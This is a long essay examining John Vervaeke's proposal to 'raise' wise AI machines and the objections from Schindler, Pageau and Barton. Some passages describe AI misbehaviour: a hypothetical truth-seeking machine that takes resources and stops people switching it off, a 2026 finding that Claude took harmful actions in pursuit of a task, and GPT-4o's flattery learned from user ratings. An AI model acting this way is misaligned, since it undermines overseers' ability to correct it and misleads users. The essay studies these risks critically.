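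Vervaeke mentioned the trade-off in 2024 without spelling out the argument. Presumably he means that every machine has to settle somewhere between rigid and flexible, and that machines that settle elsewhere can detect what it misses. The arithmetic supports building varied machines, but it doesn't require them to have any relationship with one another, because averaging is a simple calculation and a developer could run the whole group inside one program.

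Vervaeke draws his account of the relationship from the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who argued that people become fully self-aware only when others recognise them and they recognise those others in return. In Hegel's story of the master and the slave, the master forces the slave to recognise him but gets little from it, because he doesn't think the slave's opinion counts. Robert Brandom, a living philosopher whom Vervaeke cites, develops this into an account of standards, in which someone who answers to no one can't tell being right from seeming right to themselves. They need critics, and the criticism has authority only if they accept that the critics are entitled to give it.

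On this view, machines that corrected themselves in the full sense would have to accept one another as critics, and would develop a culture over time. Building them would then raise ethical questions as well as financial ones, because their makers would have to decide what they owed to a community with its own needs and standards. Vervaeke pointed to research on social robots by the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum and others, and said it could combine with language models and artificial life in ways that most people discussing AI ignore.

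Hegel's argument shows that a lone machine would have trouble holding itself to a standard, but its critics could be people. Children learn standards from adults, and Vervaeke's own plan for raising machines depends on people teaching those machines standards too.

### Theorems without bodies

Since 2023 developers have instead used reinforcement learning to train models that work through a problem at length before answering, and these models can notice a failed step and try another. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress on three of the four measures of capability sped up at around the time this began. By late 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which gw mentions in passing. A long proof is useless if one essential step is wrong, so the model must have been good at finding its errors, even though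 it had no body, no needs and no society of fellow machines.

If "self-correction" means finding and fixing mistakes in one's work, then Vervaeke had the order wrong, because that ability came first, without the rest. He could reply that he meant something broader, since his "rationality" also covers the self-deception of a mathematician who checks every line of his work but misjudges his own marriage. Mathematics also offers unusually clear feedback. The measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Progress there may not have accelerated because developers haven't concentrated on training for such restricted conditions. If so, the ability to recover from errors may depend on practice in a particular kind of setting.

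The theorems therefore don't refute his account of rationality, but they show that solving very hard problems requires much less than rationality in his sense. They do weaken his expectation that commercial pressure will lead companies to build living machines. If companies can get reliable enough work from machines that don't care, they will respond to losses from erratic behaviour by paying for more checking, and they may never have a commercial reason to build anything that lives.

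### Schindler's doubt about making life

D. C. Schindler, the Catholic philosopher on Lowry's panel, agreed with Vervaeke that intelligence probably requires life, and doubted that anyone can make a living thing. For Schindler, intelligence is a way of being before it is a way of behaving, while engineers ask whether a machine behaves intelligently. He argued that an organism has a unity that comes before its parts and relates them to each other, whereas a maker starts with the parts. He applied the Christian creed's phrase "begotten, not made" to living things because they pass on a unity they already have.

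Vervaeke replied with the example of aeroplanes. For most of history only living things could fly. Then engineers worked out aerodynamics, and nobody says that a plane merely simulates flight or that its passengers didn't really get to Dallas. Engineers also learned that flight in general doesn't require one part to provide both lift and thrust, as a bird's wing does.

Schindler answered that flying is still an activity, and that somebody can build a thing that flies without building a bird or anything that experiences being one. This is a good answer, and Vervaeke's own position requires it to be partly right. He denies that present chatbots are intelligent, however well they perform, so he can't hold that performance is enough. The aeroplane supports only his narrower claim that people can sometimes produce the real thing in a new way.

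His second reply is that engineers set up conditions in which a neural network organises itself, rather than putting it together like a table. He places this self-organisation between making and living, and says that LLMs are nowhere near the living end. But biologists increasingly explain organisms through constraints that the whole places on its parts, and Vervaeke thinks researchers could use the same principles to get a living whole to emerge. His students were working on systems of chemicals that speed up their own production and solve problems.

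Schindler objected that a constraint acts on something that is already there, and asked where the unity comes from. He suggested that engineers might have to derive it from an existing organism, by something like cloning, which he found frightening. Vervaeke replied that a human body is a society of billions of cells, so the difference between an organism and an organised group may be one of degree. He suspected they had reached a clash of intuitions.

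Vervaeke could have made a stronger reply: on the standard scientific account, the first living things arose from chemicals that weren't alive. If that is right, a living unity has emerged at least once without a living parent, and Schindler would need to explain why it couldn't happen again in a laboratory. He could say that chemistry alone doesn't account for the first case either, but then his objection would rest on a much larger claim about nature. Vervaeke accepts that the attempt might fail, and says that failure would be good evidence that living things have something machines can't have.

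### A harder line after 2023?

Vervaeke's public statements about the second threshold have become more discouraging. In April 2023 he saw no long-term barrier to real machine intelligence. On the panel in early 2024 he gave a "qualified yes" when asked whether a machine could have genuine insight, but he ruled out LLMs in their current form and any purely mechanical computation.

*Naturalizing relevance realization*, a paper he published later in 2024 with Johannes Jaeger and others, argues that an algorithm can never capture all of that process. An algorithm needs a well-defined problem, with the possible moves and the meaning of success fixed beforehand. An organism's world doesn't come in that form, so the organism has to turn a vague situation into a definite problem before it can apply any rule. If another algorithm did that work, it would need a well-defined problem of its own, and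 so on. Jaeger and his colleagues trace this ability to the way living things produce themselves, anticipate and adapt.

This doesn't rule out machines that do the job well enough. Chatbots usually interpret vague requests sensibly, and the paper's argument doesn't establish the limits of that ability.

In May 2025, Vervaeke gave a lecture called *What AI Can Never Be*. He distinguished four kinds of knowing: knowing that something is true, knowing how to do something, knowing what a situation is like from the inside, and the knowing that comes from being a certain kind of creature in a certain kind of world. LLMs work mainly with the first. The lecture's published description is narrower than its title. It says that "the current paradigm" can't produce consciousness, agency or true understanding, and it still discusses what people must do if they want wise machines.

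These statements are consistent if an artificial living thing would be more than a program, in which case Vervaeke has changed his emphasis more than his view. The new emphasis still matters for the choices, because it means that software alone could not cross the second threshold, so nobody could cross it by accident while improving a chatbot.

### Mammon

All of this assumes that people will make these choices, but Jonathan Pageau thinks competition has already determined them. In his view, companies rush out AI because they fear coming last, and the enormous cost makes the whole effort depend on whoever has capital. Pageau calls the force behind this mammon, the biblical name for wealth as a master. He means that competition can drive everyone in it without anyone controlling it, as in an arms race. His example is Elon Musk, who described OpenAI's work as the most dangerous thing in the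 world and then built his own chatbot.

Vervaeke agreed with much of this. He first answered that people inside the companies were listening to him and trying to persuade their colleagues. He couldn't name them, so nobody else can judge their influence. He claimed only that the chance of success was well above zero.

He also repeated that erratic machines would cost too much. If an atomic bomb kept dissolving whenever someone tried to build it, he said, funding would stop. Pageau replied that the machines wouldn't sacrifice themselves, "they'll sacrifice us". Pageau was talking about scapegoats, but his point also holds economically, because a company has a strong reason to fix failures it pays for and a much weaker one to fix those that fall on other people.

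Vervaeke's best precedent is nuclear weapons, which rival states constrained out of fear. Schindler objected that those states had kept improving the weapons. Vervaeke cited the SALT agreements on strategic arms between the United States and the Soviet Union, but conceded that both sides had found ways around the treaties.

Events in 2026 partly support each of them. In September, six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summarizes the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Unlike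 the nuclear treaties, this accord doesn't bind the two main rivals.

OpenAI's release of its loss figures is more favorable to Vervaeke's view. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and that none should cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit is very close to what Vervaeke means by a threshold. Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing his company's own curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The two competitors gave each other useful information for the sake of shared restraint, which we would not expect from Pageau's account.

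Anthropic also warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, as Lorica notes. Similarly, after the first SALT agreement capped the number of missile launchers, both sides put more warheads on each missile.

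## Raising wise machines: the proposal, Coyne's books and Pageau's objections

Suppose people do build machines that maintain and correct themselves. Since Vervaeke doubts that programmed rules could keep such machines safe, he wants people to raise them instead. His summary on Climbing Mount Sophia and his related talks give a plan with five steps:

1. Build machines that can care about things, which in his view means giving them needs of their own.
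2. Direct that care towards what is true, good and beautiful, and not towards whatever people happen to want.
3. Let the machines discover how little they know. However powerful they become, reality will be too complex for them to master, and he hopes this will make them humble.
4. Bring them up in a community, so that they adopt its standards as their own.
5. Make people wiser, and put more wisdom into what they write, because machines learn from both.

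Vervaeke calls machines raised this way silicon sages. The last step is needed because wisdom, unlike intelligence, doesn't develop by itself. Children become intelligent if adults feed them, talk to them and don't brutalise them, so developers can find intelligent people to imitate almost anywhere. Wise people are much rarer, and Vervaeke doubts that many work in AI. He finds some hope in this, since developers who want wise machines will first have to seek wisdom themselves.

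Adding to the written record would be a hard way to change it. Meta trained its Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Plato's complete works come to roughly a million tokens, or one part in 15 million. But developers can show a model some texts more often than others, or save a small set for the end of training, so a few people choosing texts carefully could have more effect than millions writing wiser posts.

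### "Align them to God"

Vervaeke sums up the second step as "align them to God". He follows the theologian Paul Tillich, who described God as the ground of being, which is whatever makes it possible for anything to exist and for anyone to know it. This God is not a person or a thing and doesn't give orders. Nobody can fully understand the ground of being, so a machine devoted to it would always have more to learn. If people get this right, Vervaeke says, they won't have to worry about how the machines treat them.

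Vervaeke sees three possible outcomes. The machines may become enlightened, which means something like taking wisdom as far as possible, and help people do the same. They may fail, in which case people will learn what is special about themselves and get better at cultivating it. Or they may become enlightened and leave, as the AI characters do in the film *Her*, which he considers the least likely. In his April 2023 preview, he imagined the sages bringing the whole world to enlightenment, after which it wouldn't matter that they had surpassed us.

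Schindler joked that the machines might ask us to leave. More seriously, Vervaeke treats failure as an instructive experiment without mentioning that machines that failed at the second step would already have completed the first. They would have needs, reasons to protect themselves, and a strong concern for something other than what their makers intended.

### From truth to people

Even if the machines came to love the truth, it isn't clear why they would be kind. The standard reason for doubt is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. The thesis is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open how likely any of them are.

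A machine whose highest goal was to learn how a new virus spreads could observe the outbreak for years, but it would struggle to separate the causes, because people who catch the virus differ from those who don't in their jobs, homes and health. Or it could infect a thousand people chosen at random and have a much clearer answer in a month. Concern for the truth favours the second plan, and so does humility, because a machine that distrusts its own theories has more reason to test them. People have done similar things. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed about 400 Black men with syphilis to learn how the disease develops, and withheld penicillin after it became the standard treatment.

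A truth-seeker could also harm people without experimenting on them. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Research takes energy and computing power, and a machine can't learn once it is switched off, so a truth-seeker would have reasons to take resources from people and to stop them from switching it off.

Vervaeke asks for machines that care about the good as well as the true, and a machine that cared about the good wouldn't infect anybody. But it would first have to learn what is good. If it learns from people, its makers are giving it human values after all. If it works this out alone, they are relying on Plato's idea that anyone who really understands the good will want it. If Plato was right, many of Bostrom's combinations are impossible for a mind that understands enough. Philosophers still disagree about this after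 more than two thousand years, so it is a risky assumption for a safety plan.

Vervaeke argues from history that enlightened people have extended their compassion to other people, other sentient beings and reality itself, and that none of them simply left. The traditions he draws on are less reassuring. In early Buddhist texts, the Buddha is at first inclined not to teach, until a god persuades him. Buddhists also tell of solitary buddhas who reach enlightenment without founding a community. In Plato's *Republic*, philosophers who have escaped from the cave don't want to go back, and the city has to compel them.

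Human sages are a poor sample. They all began as helpless children in a species that evolved to live in groups, so their compassion may owe more to that than to insight. People also tend to reserve the word "sage" for those who are compassionate, so a brilliant inquirer who saw through every illusion but cared about nobody would not have been remembered as one.

The argument from Hegel gives Vervaeke better support. If a machine needs critics to hold itself to a standard, it has a reason not to kill or deceive them. But other machines could serve as critics, and a machine could respect people's judgement without caring whether they suffer. Schindler raised a related doubt about whether a machine that corrects itself could also recognise someone else as a being in their own right. Vervaeke answered that insight includes love for the reality it reveals. But a virologist may love what she discovers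 about a virus without wishing the virus well.

### Programming or mentoring?

Vervaeke says the only alternatives are programming and mentoring. On Voices with Vervaeke, he compared an imposed code to demonic possession, because the machine would be obeying something foreign to it. He is always surprised when people ask how anyone could align a machine, since adults already do something similar with children, imperfectly but mostly successfully.

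At least one developer now combines the two. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, a long document used in training that describes the character it wants the model to have. Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to laying down rules, and it explains its reasons in the hope that Claude will agree with them. It wants Claude to care about the truth, and it hopes that if there is a true ethics binding on all rational beings, Claude will be good by that standard. This approach is close to what Vervaeke proposed.

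But Anthropic also keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anybody make biological weapons. For now, it also asks Claude to give not undermining human oversight priority over its own broader ethical judgement. Claude may object or refuse to take part, but it may not deceive or sabotage the people overseeing it. Anthropic reasons that training is unreliable, so a model could end up with bad values without anyone, including the model, noticing.

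That is a strong reason, and parents act on it too. They want their children to develop good judgement, but until then they don't let them play with the stove. In 2026 Anthropic itself found that Claude would take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, which suggests that the precaution is necessary.

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, look for a way to make machines wise without creating artificial life. They treat wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that exact methods can't solve. Some of these strategies are rules of thumb, and others are metacognitive, meaning they manage one's own thinking, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge or considering another person's point of view. They think AI is especially weak at metacognition, and that better metacognition would make machines more reliable in new situations, easier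 to understand, more cooperative and safer. For example, a medical chatbot with good metacognition would notice that a patient's symptoms didn't fit any pattern it knew and send the patient to a doctor.

Developers can work on a chatbot's ability to understand another person's point of view without deciding whether the chatbot cares about anything. This doesn't answer Bostrom, however, because that ability is as useful for swindling people as for helping them.

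### Coyne's books

Shawn Coyne contacted Vervaeke almost immediately after the video came out. He thought the video was important but too academic, and offered to make it accessible. On Into the Impossible, he said they had considered titles about a war before he settled on *Mentoring the Machines*, which he took from Vervaeke's comparison of AI to a child. Coyne writes most of the narrative, metaphors and analogies, while Vervaeke is responsible for the argument and the science.

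They planned four short books that would follow the structure of the essay. *Orientation*, which introduces their way of looking at AI, came out at the end of July 2023. *Origins* tells the history as a series of attempts to crack codes. According to the publisher's description, people cracked nature's energy code with the atomic bomb in 1945 and its information code with DNA in 1953, and in 1956 a small group met to crack the human mind. *Thresholds* and *Alignment* were due by the end of 2023, but Coyne was still writing *Thresholds* in early 2024, and neither book seems to have appeared. They would have set out the choices and the proposal in detail, so Vervaeke's talks remain the main source for both. Coyne did edit Mastropietro and Vervaeke's *Awakening from the Meaning Crisis* (2024), the first volume of a book based on the lectures.

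When they announced the series, Vervaeke and Coyne said the solution had to come from the commons, meaning the ordinary cooperation of neighbours, and not from governments or companies. Coyne compared it to greeting a new neighbour, and Vervaeke added that you tell them which day the rubbish goes out. Neighbours can influence the text a machine takes in, but they can't retrain a machine that a company owns.

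The comparison with children also leaves out a difference in risk. Suppose 1% of upbringings go badly wrong. Among a million children raised separately, about 10,000 will turn out dangerous, and the other 990,000 can restrain them. Now suppose a company raises one machine and makes a million copies. The expected number of dangerous machines is still 10,000, but there is a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a million, with no well-raised copies to restrain them.

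Coyne makes his own argument about caring, based on his work as an editor. He used to tell his son stories about a boy made of concrete, and once asked him to write one. The son had ChatGPT write it. Coyne found the result pedestrian because things changed only on the surface, and nobody changed their mind or grew. He thinks the model can't do better because it doesn't care about the questions that stories are meant to answer.

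One story written from a short request is weak evidence, and Vervaeke's similar argument from bad philosophy essays is out of date. Coyne himself hopes that people with AI helpers will one day produce a new *Hobbit* every week, and those people could supply the caring.

### Can we make something wiser than ourselves?

Pageau thinks the comparison with children is wrong. He argues that children come from their parents' nature, whereas we make machines. He doesn't see how machines could be more than derivatives of our minds, and thinks they would either increase some people's power or be parasites on human thought. Vervaeke replied that we make our children too, culturally as well as biologically.

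A derivative can surpass its source in some respects. OpenAI's model learned from human mathematicians and then solved a problem that none of them had solved. Vervaeke's example was his students, some of whom now surpass him and come back to share what they have learned. But he is closer to Pageau on wisdom than he sounds, since he thinks machines can't become wise unless people provide good examples. Pageau suspects that we are building these machines because we have lost our wisdom, like the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants the brooms because he doesn't know why he shouldn't. Vervaeke agreed and fell back on his argument that erratic machines will cost too much.

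Pageau also doubts that anything so powerful could resemble a sage. In his Orthodox tradition, nobody knows who the people are who hold up the world by their prayers. When wise people become too visible, others hate them and want to kill them. Vervaeke asked him to imagine machines that had grown as much in care and humility as in problem-solving, and that could adapt to each person as Socrates did. Such machines are possible, but Vervaeke himself says that intelligence is a poor guide to rationality and a worse one to wisdom, so better problem-solving gives little reason to expect them.

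Socrates also spoke to only a few people at a time. Barton looks forward to a sage that everyone could talk to at once, but any bad advice it gave could reach all of them.

### Idols, divination and habit

Pageau's fear of idolatry is mainly about people, who tend to worship what they make. He thinks those who look up to AI will unknowingly give power to its owners. His daughter received a Quebec government survey, sent to students but not their parents, asking whether they would tell their problems to an AI counsellor. He compares this to the Book of Revelation, in which people worship a speaking image that someone else animates.

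Vervaeke takes the danger seriously and says that cults are already forming around AI. He chose the name "silicon sages" to make clear that the machines should be beings who are humbled by the same things as we are and live in community with us, not gods. But this only addresses the machines' character, and people could still worship them, as they have worshipped many teachers who never asked for it.

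Making a machine humble doesn't settle who controls it, either. Owners can use an obedient machine sage to rule others, but if it follows only its own standards, nobody can correct it when those are wrong. Anthropic tries to avoid both problems by asking Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. It also asks Claude not to resist being corrected or shut down by Anthropic, which means the public still has to trust the company.

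Pageau's strangest objection is that training an AI resembles divination. Ancient diviners threw objects and interpreted the patterns, and he thinks developers do something similar when people repeatedly judge a model's text. Human language contains motives that people don't understand, such as the urge to find a scapegoat, so developers may "catch something" without knowing what it is. He mentions Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in early 2023 behaved like a paranoid former lover. That behaviour was easy to recognise, but he worries that other patterns won't be.

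His point can be understood without the religious language. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become absurdly flattering. Part of the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, in which people had rewarded flattery that nobody had asked for.

Vervaeke largely agreed with Pageau, and replied that the ancient Greeks distinguished divination, which they cultivated with reverence, from sorcery, which they condemned. Schindler explained that divination is listening to a higher power, while sorcery is trying to use it for your own ends. By that standard, most use of chatbots is closer to sorcery. Vervaeke also pointed out that language contains the teachings of the Buddha, Plato and Jesus, who opposed the logic of sacrifice. Those teachings are surely in the training data already, so what matters is how much they influence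 the model.

Schindler himself worries most that we will align ourselves with the machines. When a drug treats part of a psychological disorder, he says, people begin to reinterpret the mind to fit the drug. If AI designs our homes, menus and music, we may gradually adapt to it and pick up what he calls "habits of heartlessness". For example, someone who gets used to a listener that never tires or needs anything in return may start to find friends too demanding.

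This could happen with ordinary chatbots, even if nobody builds a silicon sage. Vervaeke didn't answer this point directly on the panel, though he expects some people to "give in and become cyborgs". His plan also relies on machines changing the people who deal with them, since he hopes that raising machines will make their teachers wiser. Those changes could be for the worse.

### Barton's Christian case

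In the essay, Vervaeke implied that Christianity would have trouble responding to AI. Barton, who runs a technology company as well as Vervaeke's foundation, admitted that many Christians respond badly. Some treat Revelation as a forecast, although Christians have made such forecasts for two thousand years without success. Others dismiss the science or insist that a machine could never have a soul. Vervaeke fears that a church that stakes its faith on that claim will look ridiculous if machines do everything people can do.

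Barton finds a better approach in C. S. Lewis's Space Trilogy, in which intelligent beings on other planets have their own relationships with God. As he recalls, Lewis compares the evil done on Mars to a line and the evil done on Earth to a square. If the majestic beings of Venus fell, the evil would be like a cube. Barton takes this as a reason to form powerful machines with great care from the start. If the machines fell anyway, he would trust God to redeem them, but that would reassure only people who share his faith.

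Vervaeke asked what Christians would do if a silicon sage proved as profound as Jesus. Barton said they should rejoice. Vervaeke suggested they could still regard Jesus as the one who matters most to human beings, because he was human.

Vervaeke also asked what Christianity could add to the Greek philosophy it had absorbed. Barton's answer was agape, the kind of love parents give a newborn who has done nothing to earn it, and he spoke of "loving up" the machines. Vervaeke agreed, and accepted the conversation as an amendment to his essay. Agape may be more important to the plan than either of them said, because it is love for persons, and a machine could be devoted to truth without having that love. But the machines would have to learn to give this love as well as receive it, and neither man explained how they would learn to do so.
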